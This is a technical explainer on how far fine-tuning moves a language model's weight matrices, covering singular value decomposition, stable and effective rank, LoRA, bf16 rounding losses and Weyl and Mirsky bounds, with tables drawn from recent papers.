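# Small weight updates in fine-tuned language models: how far a layer can move while keeping its dominant singular directions

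## A layer's weights, their singular directions, and the update fine-tuning adds

A large language model computes its output from its weights, which are millions or billions of numbers stored in rectangular tables called matrices. Pretraining sets those numbers by having the model predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is any further training, usually on much less data and with a narrower aim, such as answering like an assistant, solving mathematics problems or refusing dangerous requests. For each matrix that fine-tuning changes, the update is ΔW = W′ − W, where W is the matrix before fine-tuning (the base weights) and W′ is the matrix afterwards. The base model is whatever model the fine-tuning started from, which may be a raw pretrained model or a finished assistant with safety training of its own.

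Fine-tuning updates tend to be small relative to the weights. In *GRRR*, Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026) read the earlier literature as showing that post-training (the fine-tuning a developer does between pretraining and release) mostly makes small changes to the pretrained weights and rarely rewrites them. But a weight matrix W acts strongly on some inputs and weakly on others, so even a small total change could alter the directions on which it acts most strongly. The rest of this section introduces the linear algebra needed to work out how far W can move before those directions change, and describes the main kinds of fine-tuning.

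### What a weight matrix does

Nearly all current language models are transformers. For every token (a word or a piece of one), a transformer keeps a vector, or list of numbers, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far, and it has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by weight matrices, and "writes" to it by adding its result back through another matrix.

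In most of the models discussed below, each layer has seven such matrices. Four (query, key, value and output) belong to attention, which moves information between tokens. The other three (gate, up and down) belong to the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which processes each token's vector separately. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) counts 168 of these matrices in the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B and 252 in Qwen3-8B.

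A matrix with m rows and n columns turns an input of n numbers into an output of m numbers. The singular value decomposition (SVD) breaks that operation into independent parts. It writes any matrix as

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

where each v is an input direction of length one, each u is an output direction of length one, and each σ is a singular value, a strength that is never negative. The v's are all perpendicular to one another, and so are the u's. By convention the terms run from the largest σ to the smallest. To apply W to an input x, take the terms one at a time: measure how much of x lies along v₁, multiply by σ₁, and put that amount along u₁. Then do the same for the other terms and add up the results. Qi and colleagues describe each triple of u, σ and v as a route from an input pattern to an output pattern, with the singular value as the route's gain.

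A three-by-three matrix will serve as the running example:

W = diag(1, 0.5, 0.4)

which has 1, 0.5 and 0.4 down the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The input (1, 1, 1) comes out as (1, 0.5, 0.4). The singular values are the diagonal entries, and the singular directions are the three coordinate axes. The example is special in one way: its input and output directions coincide. In general they don't. A matrix with a 1 in row 2, column 1 reads along the first axis and writes along the second.

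Nothing is lost by working with a diagonal matrix, because every matrix becomes diagonal once its inputs are expressed in terms of the v's and its outputs in terms of the u's. The update can go into the same coordinates, and this makes it much easier to interpret. An entry of ΔW on the diagonal strengthens or weakens an existing route. An entry off the diagonal, in row i and column j, sends some of input direction j to output direction i, where the base matrix sent none. (Where a matrix has more rows than columns, or the reverse, part of the update can fall outside these coordinates altogether.)

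The dominant directions are the singular directions with the k largest singular values, where the analyst chooses k. They span one dominant subspace on the input side and another on the output side. The spectral gap is the difference between the k-th singular value and the next one down. With k = 1, the example's dominant subspace is the first axis and the gap is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With k = 2, it is the plane of the first two axes and the gap is only 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, so a modest change to W could displace the second direction from the top two.

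### Measuring the update

*Spectral Methods for Data Science* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard definitions of two measures of a matrix's size, the Frobenius norm and the spectral norm. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. For the example, it is √(1 + 0.25 + 0.16) = √1.41 ≈ 1.187. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, which is 1 in the example. It is the greatest length the matrix can give to an input of length one.

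Displacement is the Frobenius norm of the update, and relative displacement is that norm divided by the Frobenius norm of W. People who call an update small usually mean that its relative displacement is small. Relative displacement is easy to compute and counts every changed entry, but it doesn't measure how the changes are arranged in the matrix.

Suppose fine-tuning moves the example by a displacement of 0.12, about 10% of 1.187. A concentrated update might put the whole 0.12 into a single entry, say row 3, column 1. Its only nonzero singular value is 0.12, so its spectral norm is also 0.12. The output for an input of length one along the first axis changes by 0.12, while outputs for inputs along the other two axes stay the same. A spread-out update might instead add 0.0693 to each of the three diagonal entries. Its Frobenius norm is also √(3 × 0.0693²) = 0.12, but its spectral norm is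 only 0.0693, and the output for every input of length one changes by 0.0693.

In three dimensions, the two spectral norms differ by a factor of √3, about 1.7. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the factor can reach √4096 = 64, so two updates with the same displacement can differ 64-fold in the largest change they make to an input of a given length. Stable rank, the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm, measures how spread out an update is. It is 1 for the concentrated update and 3 for the spread-out one. W has a stable rank of 1.41 because its first direction holds 1/1.41, or 71%, of the sum of squares. Real weight matrices are much less dominated by one direction than this toy example. Altaf found that the top direction of a pretrained matrix in Qwen2.5-0.5B holds 2.2% of the sum of squares on average.

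The remaining quantity is rotation, the angle by which directions turn. For one direction, it is the angle between the old and new directions. For a subspace, comparing directions one by one can mislead, because many different pairs of perpendicular directions span the same plane. If the first two axes each turn by 45° within the plane they span, the plane stays the same.

Principal angles avoid the problem. If the columns of U are the k old directions and the columns of U′ are the k new ones, the singular values of the k-by-k matrix UᵀU′ are the cosines of the k principal angles. For example, if the old plane contains the first two axes, and the new plane contains the first axis and a direction tilted 30° from the second axis towards the third, then UᵀU′ is diag(1, 0.866) and the principal angles are 0° and 30°. The 45° turn within the plane gives two angles of 0°, because the plane itself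 doesn't change.

Many papers condense these angles into a single overlap score. *Reuse or Relearn?* (Turkoglu, Marsocci and colleagues, 2026), a study of fine-tuned image and satellite-data models, averages the squared cosines on each side, then averages the input and output sides. A score of 1 means the dominant subspaces did not move. The 30° example gives (1 + 0.75)/2 = 0.875 for its one side, before the two sides are averaged.

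### Where updates come from

Two choices define a fine-tuning run, and they are independent of each other: what the training rewards, and which numbers it may change.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate good answers to example prompts. It minimises the average of −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability the model gives to the target answer y after the prompt x (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*). In reinforcement-learning fine-tuning (RL), the model writes its own answers and training raises their average score. The score can come from a second model trained on human preferences, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback. It can also come from a fixed check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, and *Sparsity Curse* (2026) calls this variant reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Developers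 of reasoning models typically run SFT first and then RL. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers, one of which is marked as better, without a separate scoring model.

Full fine-tuning, the simplest approach, trains every entry of the weight matrices, so ΔW can be any matrix. Each fine-tuned version is a complete new copy of the model, which takes a lot of storage.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the usual cheaper option, and it originates with Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. It freezes W and trains two thin matrices beside it, so that the layer computes with

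W + (α/r)BA

where W has m rows and n columns, B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. Everything the update reads from the input must pass through the r numbers that A produces, so the update has at most r nonzero singular values, however long the training runs. The saving is large. A query matrix in GPT-3 is 12,288 by 12,288, about 151 million entries, while A and B at r = 4 hold 98,304 numbers between them. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough even at that size. After training, one can add the product to W once and for all, and the fine-tuned model then runs at exactly the speed of the base model.

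The update is multiplied by α/r, so the constant α sets its scale. With the Adam optimiser, changing α has roughly the same effect as changing the learning rate, so Hu and colleagues fixed α at the first r they tried. Dividing by r reduces the need to retune other settings when the rank changes. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) tested two common conventions. Setting α = 2r makes the multiplier 2 at every rank, while fixing α = 8 makes it 1 at r = 8 and 0.125 at r = 64.

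Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the product BA is zero and the model is initially identical to the base model. A can't also start at zero because the gradient for B (the values training uses to update each entry) is proportional to A, and the gradient for A is proportional to B. If both were zero, neither would ever change.

LoRA limits the number of directions in the update but not its size. This limit also forces the update to be concentrated. An update with at most r nonzero singular values has a stable rank of at most r, so its spectral norm is at least its displacement divided by √r. At r = 8, the spectral norm is at least 35% of the displacement, compared with 1.6% for a perfectly spread update of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix. Concentrated updates can add strong directions that the base matrix lacked, which Shuttleworth and colleagues named intruder dimensions.

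### Why anyone asks

A developer who fine-tunes a model wants to add new behaviour and keep the old abilities. Forgetting is the loss of abilities the base model had, measured on data or tasks outside the fine-tuning set. For example, Shuttleworth and colleagues took copies of the language model LLaMA2-7B that other researchers had fine-tuned on code or mathematics, and measured forgetting by the models' average score on three unrelated tests of common sense and school science.

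Fine-tuning can improve the target skill while substantially weakening others. In one run reported in *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), ordinary SFT on mathematics raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average over six mathematics benchmarks from 36.5 to 37.8 but lowered its score on an instruction-following test from 64.2 to 54.5. The damage was uneven, as the model's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose by about three points.

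Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat became less safe after fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, two benign instruction datasets. Later models show the same effect. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) attributes much of the loss of refusals to the generic drift that harmless fine-tuning causes. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) consider the field's central puzzle to be why training a model on something like mathematics weakens unrelated safeguards.

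Many people take a small weight update as a sign that fine-tuning has left a layer's processing mostly unchanged. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026), which studies a model of orbital motion, reports relative displacements under 2% in the early layers and infers that their basic processing "remains largely intact". The same intuition underlies the penalty that holds weights close to their pretrained values, which *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) lists among the standard remedies for forgetting.

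A small displacement limits how much a single matrix's output can change. For any input of length one, the outputs of the fine-tuned and base matrices differ by at most the spectral norm of ΔW, which never exceeds the displacement. But a model chains hundreds of matrices together, and its behaviour may depend heavily on a few directions that a small update happens to affect.

Two experiments suggest that the size of a weight update is not enough to judge its effect. Altaf re-examined a 2025 claim that post-training is superficial because it barely changes the effective rank of the weights, a measure of how many directions a matrix effectively uses. A random update of the same size also left the effective rank almost unchanged, even when it cut the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 60% to 5%. Turkoglu and colleagues, working with image and satellite-data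 models, compared fine-tuning with random updates of equal Frobenius norm. The random updates turned the dominant subspaces far less than fine-tuning did, so the rotation could not be inferred from the norm alone.

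## How large fine-tuning updates are, and how many directions they use

Measured fine-tuning updates range from 0.03% to more than 150% of the size of the base weights. The widest survey, by Qi and colleagues, compared models before and after each of 29 training stages, in families with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Altaf measured thirteen more pairs of released models, the largest with 8 billion parameters.

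| Training stage | Measured by | Relative displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Base to SFT, 11 runs | Qi and colleagues | 0.6% to 29% |
| Base to instruction-following release, 7 pairs | Altaf | 1.2% to 12.7% |
| SFT to RL or DPO, 12 runs | Qi and colleagues | 0.03% to 0.7% |
| Base directly to RL, 4 runs | Qi and colleagues | 0.1% to 0.5% |
| Base to maths or code specialist, 3 pairs | Altaf | 89% to 156% |

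RL and DPO move the weights very little. In pipelines that run SFT and then RL, the RL step was 0.4% to 17% of the length of the whole update. RL updates are also small when no SFT comes before them (fourth row).

That row leaves out two RL runs for which Qi and colleagues report displacements of about 8%, because those figures probably come from comparing a model with the wrong parent. For one run, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, they used Qwen3-14B, a finished, post-trained model, as the parent. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, list the parent as Qwen3-14B-Base and found that 68% of the stored weights were identical to that parent's. An SFT model from the same project shows almost the same displacement, and the two updates point in nearly the same direction (cosine 0.98). Qi and colleagues conclude that the choice between SFT and RL hardly matters once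 data and compute are matched. But the two updates would also look this similar if both comparisons mostly measured the gap between the base and the finished Qwen3-14B. Altaf reports a gap of 8.4% between the base and finished versions of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. The second doubtful run, an agent built on that model, has a displacement of 8.1%.

Altaf ran into the same problem with OLMo 2 1B, a model with openly documented training. The SFT version has a cosine of 0.00 with the main release of the base model, where a cosine of 1 would mean that the two sets of weights, treated as long vectors, point the same way. It was fine-tuned from a different checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), which the developers published only on a side branch, and its cosine with that checkpoint is 0.995.

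The seven instruction-following releases have cosines of 0.99 or more, as their displacements imply. If fine-tuning leaves the length of the weight vector unchanged, the cosine is 1 − δ²/2, where δ is the relative displacement, so the largest of these updates, at 12.7%, gives 0.992. The specialists went through far more training on mathematics or code. Their updates are not small, and their cosines are only 0.20 to 0.60. The update to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is longer than the base weight vector, which is possible with a cosine of 0.20 or more only if the weight vector also grew by at least about 40%.

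### What sets the size

Most fine-tuning uses the Adam optimiser or a close variant. Adam divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent typical size, so the weight moves by roughly the learning rate or less at each step, however large the gradient is. The total displacement depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and how consistent the steps are in direction. It grows in proportion to the number of steps if they all point the same way, and with the square root of that number if they are unrelated.

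In Altaf's measurements, displacement grows roughly with the square root of the number of training steps. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-0.5B on Python code for 680 steps gave a displacement of 6.3, summed over all the attention and MLP matrices. Training for 1,820 steps, 2.7 times as many, gave 10.1, or 1.6 times the displacement (√2.7 ≈ 1.64). The DPO run used a quarter of the SFT run's learning rate and 570 steps instead of 1,840. Scaling the SFT displacement of 10.4 in proportion to the learning rate and the square root of the number of steps predicts 10.4 × ¼ × √(570/1840) ≈ 1.45, and the measured value was 1.37.

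What the model learns from the data affects the displacement much less. Altaf trained one copy on Wikipedia articles and another on the same articles with the words in random order. The displacements were 12.1 and 12.3, though the second copy had little to learn beyond word frequencies.

Learning rate therefore accounts for part of the gap between SFT and RL. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* that developers usually run RL at markedly lower rates. A second reason, according to Zhu and colleagues, is that RL algorithms limit how far each step may shift the probabilities of the model's answers, which also limits how far the weights can move.

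In LoRA, the multiplier α/r also matters, since raising α acts much like raising the learning rate. LoRA recipes also tend to use higher learning rates than full fine-tuning. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (Singh, 2026) reports default LoRA learning rates of 2 to 5 × 10⁻⁴ in the robot-control model code it examined, compared with 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ for typical fine-tuning.

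### The rounding trap

Some updates are small because rounding discarded most of the change. Developers usually store weights in bf16 (bfloat16), a 16-bit number format with only eight significant binary digits, so neighbouring bf16 numbers are 0.4% to 0.8% apart. Singh calculates that if training adds an update smaller than 1/512 of a bf16 weight directly to that weight, the sum rounds back to the old value.

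Near 0.01, for example, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 0.000061 apart. A step of 0.00002, the learning rate of Altaf's SFT runs, is less than half that gap, so rounding removes it. A thousand such steps in the same direction are also lost, because each starts from the same stored value.

The standard way to avoid losing small updates to rounding is to keep a 32-bit (fp32) master copy of the weights. Training adds each update to the master copy, where small steps accumulate, and rounds only the copy it computes with. Altaf's first experiments did not use a master copy, and 77 to 98% of the weights never changed, so the measured "update" was an artefact of rounding. With a master copy, about one weight in 100,000 stayed the same.

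Keeping trainable weights in bf16 with no master copy is a common mistake, at least in robotics. Singh audited 12 open code bases and found it in a default or documented recipe in 9 of them. In Singh's own runs, storing all the weights this way erased 79 to 99% of updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, and at least 96% at 10⁻⁵. The training loss still fell, so a developer watching only the loss would have missed the problem. At the lower rate, a robot model trained with one popular recipe succeeded on 4.3% of its attempts, compared with 49.3% when Singh added a full master copy.

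Rounding also explains much of an earlier finding that RL changes only a small share of a model's weights. Zhu and colleagues found that 36 to 92% of weights had the same stored bf16 value before and after RL, compared with 0.6 to 18.8% for SFT. Most of this apparent sparsity went away when they raised the RL learning rate, which made more of the updates large enough to change the stored values.

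A master copy does not prevent the effect, because RL steps are so small. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that a weight does eventually reach the next bf16 number, but typically only after many steps. *Draw Once* (2026) cites two measurements in which about 99% of the rounded weights were unchanged after a single step.

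Zhu and colleagues think rounding is only part of the explanation. They compared five RL runs that started from the same model but used different data, and found that the runs tended to change the same weights. In one layer's query matrix, 58% of the weights changed by at least one run in a pair were changed by both, compared with 43% expected by chance.

Rounding makes the smallest displacements imprecise. By a rough calculation, storing a matrix in bf16 introduces an error of about 0.15% of its Frobenius norm, and most of the RL displacements that Qi and colleagues report are between 0.1% and 0.3%. Altaf found that 39% of the entries in OLMo 2's DPO update, and 52% in its RL update, were exactly zero. A reported displacement of 0.2% is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

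### Four ways to count directions

A small update can still touch every direction of a matrix. To find out how many directions an update uses, researchers compute some kind of rank, and Altaf shows that the answer depends heavily on which kind. Call the square of a singular value the energy of its direction, so that the energies add up to the squared displacement. Four measures are in common use:

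- The threshold count is the number of singular values that are at least 1% as large as the largest one.
- The 90% energy rank is the smallest number of directions that together hold 90% of the energy.
- Effective rank divides each singular value by the sum of them all, which gives shares q₁, q₂ and so on, and then computes exp(−Σ qᵢ log qᵢ). If n singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the result is n.
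- Stable rank, as before, is the total energy divided by the energy of the strongest direction.

Suppose an update has 100 singular values, one equal to 10 and the other 99 equal to 1. All of them pass the 1% threshold, so the threshold count is 100. The effective rank is about 88, the 90% energy rank is 81, and the stable rank is 199/100, or about 2. The four measures differ in how much weight they give to the strongest direction.

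Interpreting such a figure requires knowing the value for a matrix with no structure. Altaf's baseline is the difference between two random initialisations of the same model, which is pure noise. Random matrix theory predicts that an m-by-n matrix of independent random entries has a stable rank close to mn/(√m + √n)², which is a quarter of the maximum for a square matrix. The baseline matched this prediction to within 0.01 for every matrix shape in the model.

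The table gives Altaf's averages over the 168 matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B. The first four columns of figures are percentages of the maximum possible rank.

| Matrix | Threshold count | Effective rank | 90% energy rank | Stable rank | Energy in top direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT update (instructions) | 97.3 | 81.6 | 54.1 | 9.7 | 4.2% |
| Wikipedia update | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.1 | 9.3 | 4.0% |
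| Python code update | 97.5 | 81.7 | 54.3 | 9.4 | 3.8% |
| Scrambled Wikipedia update | 94.1 | 74.5 | 44.0 | 4.2 | 9.0% |
| DPO update | 96.6 | 81.0 | 53.6 | 5.3 | 5.8% |
| DPO update, half the labels swapped | 96.7 | 81.1 | 53.7 | 5.5 | 5.7% |
| Pretrained weights | 97.6 | 84.6 | 59.0 | 17.8 | 2.2% |
| Noise | 99.6 | 92.8 | 71.6 | 43.6 | 0.6% |

By threshold count, the SFT update uses 97% of the available directions, nearly the same as noise (99.6%), but its stable rank is 4.5 times lower than that of noise. Both results are correct because the update has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones, and the tail holds most of the energy. The threshold count gives every direction in the tail the same weight as the strongest. Its 1% cutoff is also arbitrary. With a 10% cutoff, the count is 79% for the SFT update and 96% for noise.

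The bounds in the next sections depend on the update's spectral norm, which is determined by its strongest direction. If that direction holds 4.2% of the energy, the spectral norm is about 20% of the displacement (√0.042 ≈ 0.20), compared with about 8% for noise. A typical SFT update in this model can therefore change an output about 2.6 times as much as a random update of equal displacement.

### Whether the shape depends on the training data

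In Altaf's controls, instruction data gave almost the same spectrum as Wikipedia or Python code. Each of the non-DPO runs used the same number of training tokens, and repeating them with another random seed and a fresh sample of data moved the stable rank by at most 0.14 percentage points. For this model, a concentrated update is therefore not a sign that instruction tuning makes a small, targeted change.

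The preference-label control is stricter. Altaf swapped the better and worse labels in a random half of the DPO answer pairs, which left no net preference to learn. On about 190 held-out pairs, the model trained on the original labels preferred the better answer 65% of the time (74% for a second seed), while the control did so 51% of the time, which is chance level. Yet the two updates had the same displacement and almost the same stable rank.

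The scrambled text gave the most concentrated update. In a second model, SmolLM2-360M, a single direction held 21% of that update's energy on average. Altaf tested whether this happens because the update mainly pushes the model towards frequent words, but found the same tendency in the SFT and code updates, and leaves the result unexplained.

The training data affected which directions the updates used. Altaf compared the 16 strongest output directions of pairs of updates to Qwen2.5-0.5B, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1. Pairs trained on the same kind of data scored 0.26 to 0.32, pairs trained on different data scored 0.20 to 0.22, and random subspaces scored 0.04. So even updates from unrelated training tend to share some directions.

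The thirteen released pairs have the same spectral shape, with threshold counts at 91 to 99% of the maximum and stable ranks 1.6 to 27 times lower than that of noise. This shape doesn't establish that two models are related, because the difference between OLMo 2's SFT model and the base model that isn't its parent has a stable rank 4.4 times lower than that of noise, much like a real update.

Altaf's updates were also more concentrated than the pretrained weights, on average. This doesn't carry over to heavier training. In five of the eleven SFT runs that Qi and colleagues measured, the update had a higher stable rank than the weights it changed. Larger updates also had higher stable ranks in their figures, though they don't discuss this. The five updates with a relative displacement below 4% had stable ranks of 11 to 64, and the six above 7% had stable ranks of 82 to 382. The comparison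 is loose because the models and data differ, but in Altaf's code runs, training for 2.7 times as many steps also raised the stable rank, from 9.4% to 11.4% of the maximum.

### Low dimension, high rank

The idea that fine-tuning needs few directions predates these measurements. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, trained 200 numbers and used a fixed random projection to turn them into changes to all the weights of RoBERTa, an early language model. This achieved 90% of full fine-tuning's performance on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. They also found that larger models tended to need fewer numbers. Altaf describes this as the idea behind LoRA.

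The argument supports LoRA only indirectly. It is about how many numbers training must be free to choose, which doesn't determine the rank of the update: a random projection of 200 numbers generally produces an update of full rank. It also shows only that a good low-dimensional solution exists, and ordinary training, which can change every weight, may reach a different one.

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) fully fine-tuned models on code and mathematics and found that the updates had a rank 10 to 100 times that of typical LoRA settings. The rank here is the 90% energy rank. The paper offers this difference as a possible reason why LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning in its tests. The updates were already high-rank at the first checkpoint, after 250 million tokens, and their rank grew with more data. The paper's section on rank is also available on HackerNoon as *How Module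 Type and Rank Impact LoRA's Effectiveness in Model Training*.

Altaf's figures agree with this and make it less surprising. A 90% energy rank of 54% means around 480 directions in an 896-by-896 matrix, far more than a LoRA of rank 8 or 16 can use. But noise has a 90% energy rank of 72%, and most of the directions counted lie in the long tail. The 2024 result therefore doesn't show that the model needs hundreds of directions to behave as it does after fine-tuning. A later section covers experiments that remove part of the update, which are needed to settle that question.

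Theoretical work on LoRA often assumes that the weight update has low rank. Zhang, Liu and Chen (2025) assume in *One-step full gradient suffices for low-rank fine-tuning, provably and efficiently* that the ideal change to the weights has some low rank r* and that the training labels contain no noise. For a linear model, they prove that the LoRA matrix that starts at zero stays within the r* singular directions of the first full gradient throughout training. The first step to that matrix is the gradient multiplied by the other, random matrix, so it contains only directions already in the gradient, and later steps stay in the same subspace. Real gradients are noisy and real full updates have long tails, so the result describes an idealised case.

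### The rank of LoRA updates during training

A LoRA update has at most r directions, but it can use them very unevenly. According to Altaf's summary, *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (2026), which used r = 64, describes a sharp head and a residual tail in the LoRA updates of both DPO and RL runs.

Liu and colleagues tracked the spectrum while training eight Llama and Qwen models on mathematics problems, with r = 16 and α = 32, at four learning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻³. They calculated effective rank from shares of the squared singular values, so it is lower than Altaf's for the same matrix. Under RL, the effective rank fell during training at every learning rate. Under SFT, it fell at the lowest and highest rates, but at the middle rates it began to rise after about 25 steps. The middle rates also gave the best results for the models that SFT improved.

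To find the cause, Liu and colleagues changed SFT into RL one ingredient at a time. Replacing the reference answers with the model's own correct answers made no qualitative difference. The pattern switched when they subtracted the group average. GRPO, the RL algorithm they used, samples several answers to each prompt, scores them, and subtracts the average score from each score. If six of eight answers are correct, a correct answer gets a weight of 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 and a wrong one gets −0.75. Adding the rest of GRPO changed little.

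They explain this with a simplified mathematical model in which two effects compete. Fitting the task strengthens the directions that already respond most, which concentrates the update in proportion to the learning rate. Random variation between batches spreads the update's energy out, and this effect grows with the square of the learning rate. Subtracting the group average cancels much of what the answers in a group have in common, which in the model weakens the spreading more than the concentrating. The subtraction also makes the update's own output directions turn faster between checkpoints, as they observed in real RL runs at low learning rates.

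Raising r doesn't necessarily make an RL run use more directions. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports a sweep in which the effective rank rose from 1.0 at r = 1 to only 13.8 at r = 64. Accuracy was broadly stable up to r = 32 and then declined. Training collapsed at r = 128 and r = 256, where the effective ranks were 9.7 and 18.0. The r = 64 run still worked with an effective rank between those two values, so effective rank alone could not have predicted the collapse.

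## What a small update does to singular values

The size and shape of an update limit how far it can move a matrix's singular values. Two classical inequalities, Weyl's and Mirsky's, give the exact limits. Measured updates mostly move the singular values far less than these limits allow, but much of the reason is simple counting, which applies to almost any small change to a large matrix.

### Two bounds

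Weyl's inequality concerns one singular value at a time. For every k,

|σₖ(W′) − σₖ(W)| ≤ ‖ΔW‖₂

where ‖ΔW‖₂ is the spectral norm of the update. An equivalent definition of σₖ makes this easy to prove. Take any k-dimensional space of inputs and find the input of length one that W stretches least. Different spaces give different answers, and σₖ is the largest of them. Adding ΔW changes the length of the output by at most ‖ΔW‖₂ for every input of length one. So the least stretch in each space changes by at most that much, and so does the largest of these least stretches.

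Mirsky's inequality concerns the whole list of singular values:

√( Σₖ (σₖ(W′) − σₖ(W))² ) ≤ ‖ΔW‖_F

The right-hand side is the displacement. Both bounds hold with equality for the spread-out update to the running example, diag(1, 0.5, 0.4). That update adds 0.0693 to each diagonal entry, so the singular values become 1.0693, 0.5693 and 0.4693. Each one moves by the update's spectral norm, 0.0693, and the list as a whole moves by the displacement, 0.12.

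Mirsky's bound also limits how many singular values can move far. An update with a displacement of 1 can move at most 100 of them by 0.1 or more, since 100 × 0.1² = 1. If one value moves by the whole displacement, no other value can move.

Neither inequality holds in reverse, so a large update can leave the singular values unchanged. Multiplying every weight by −1, for example, is a relative displacement of 200% but changes no singular value. Replacing diag(1, 0.5, 0.4) with diag(1, 0.4, 0.5) takes an update with a spectral norm of only 0.1. It also keeps the singular values the same, but it turns the second singular direction by 90°, from the second axis to the third.

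Weyl's bound covers only the singular values, so it doesn't limit how far the singular directions turn. In the example above, the update is small and no singular value changes, yet one direction turns through a right angle. *FRoD* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fine-tuning method that trains the strengths in a shared set of coordinates together with a sparse set of off-diagonal entries. Its stability theorem states Weyl's bound and concludes that the update preserves the dominant singular directions up to a deviation bounded by the update's spectral norm. The example shows that this conclusion doesn't follow. A bound on directions also has to involve the spectral gap.

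### The nearest matrix with the old singular values

*ISO* (Zhu, Cong and colleagues, 2026) proves that the left-hand side of Mirsky's inequality, the distance between the two lists of singular values, is exactly the distance from W′ to the nearest matrix with the base matrix's singular values and any singular directions. That nearest matrix has the singular directions of W′, with its singular values replaced by the base values in the same order, largest for largest.

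The proof is short. Every matrix Z in the set has the same Frobenius norm as W, so the squared distance from W′ to Z is

‖W′‖² + ‖W‖² − 2⟨W′, Z⟩

where ⟨W′, Z⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. An inequality due to John von Neumann limits that sum to Σₖ σₖ(W′)σₖ(W), and Z reaches the limit when it has the same singular directions as W′. Substituting gives Σₖ (σₖ(W′) − σₖ(W))². Mirsky's bound follows at once. W belongs to the set, so the nearest member can't be farther from W′ than W is.

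The concentrated update from the running example adds 0.12 to the entry in row 3, column 1. The singular values become 1.0085, 0.5 and 0.3966, a Euclidean distance of 0.0092 from the old ones. The updated matrix therefore lies within 0.0092 of a matrix with exactly the old singular values. That distance is 7.6% of the 0.12 that the matrix moved, compared with 100% for the spread-out update of the same size.

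### Why most small changes leave the values almost alone

Those two updates differ in where their entries lie. In the coordinates where W is diagonal, the first-order change in σₖ is the k-th diagonal entry of the update, or uₖᵀΔWvₖ in the original coordinates. Off-diagonal entries affect the singular values only at second order, so halving the off-diagonal entry from 0.12 to 0.06 would cut the rise in the top singular value to a quarter, from 0.0085 to about 0.0021.

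An m-by-n matrix has mn entries, of which min(m, n) are on the diagonal. An update with no particular structure therefore puts about 1/max(m, n) of its squared norm on the diagonal. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, that share is 1/4,096, so the vector of singular values moves by about √(1/4096) = 1/64, or 1.6%, of the update's norm.

Zhu, Cong and colleagues divide an update's diagonal share of energy by the share expected from an unstructured update. Chance would produce a ratio near 1. A ratio far below 1 would mean that the update puts less of its energy into changing the singular values than expected by chance, and a ratio far above 1 means that it puts in more.

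The 1.6% figure holds only for small updates. If an update is unrelated to W, the squared norms of the two add, so the norm of the matrix grows by a fraction of about δ²/2, where δ is the update's norm relative to W's. The singular values must therefore move by at least δ²/2 of W's norm, which is δ/2 of the update's norm. This second-order effect exceeds 1.6% when δ is above about 3%. At δ = 19%, even a random update would move the singular values by at least 9% of the update's norm. The energy ratio avoids this problem because it counts only the diagonal entries of the update.

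### Measured against chance

Zhu, Cong and colleagues applied both measures to a released 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, comparing the weights before and after each of its two training stages. The first stage, supervised training on the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, turned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B into DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The second, more than 3,000 steps of RL with verifiable rewards, produced Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B.

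| Measure | Supervised stage | RL stage |
|---|---|---|
| Movement of the list of values, as a share of the displacement (mean) | about 32% | about 2% |
| Energy ratio, by matrix type | 89 to 1,364 | 1.02 to 1.35 |

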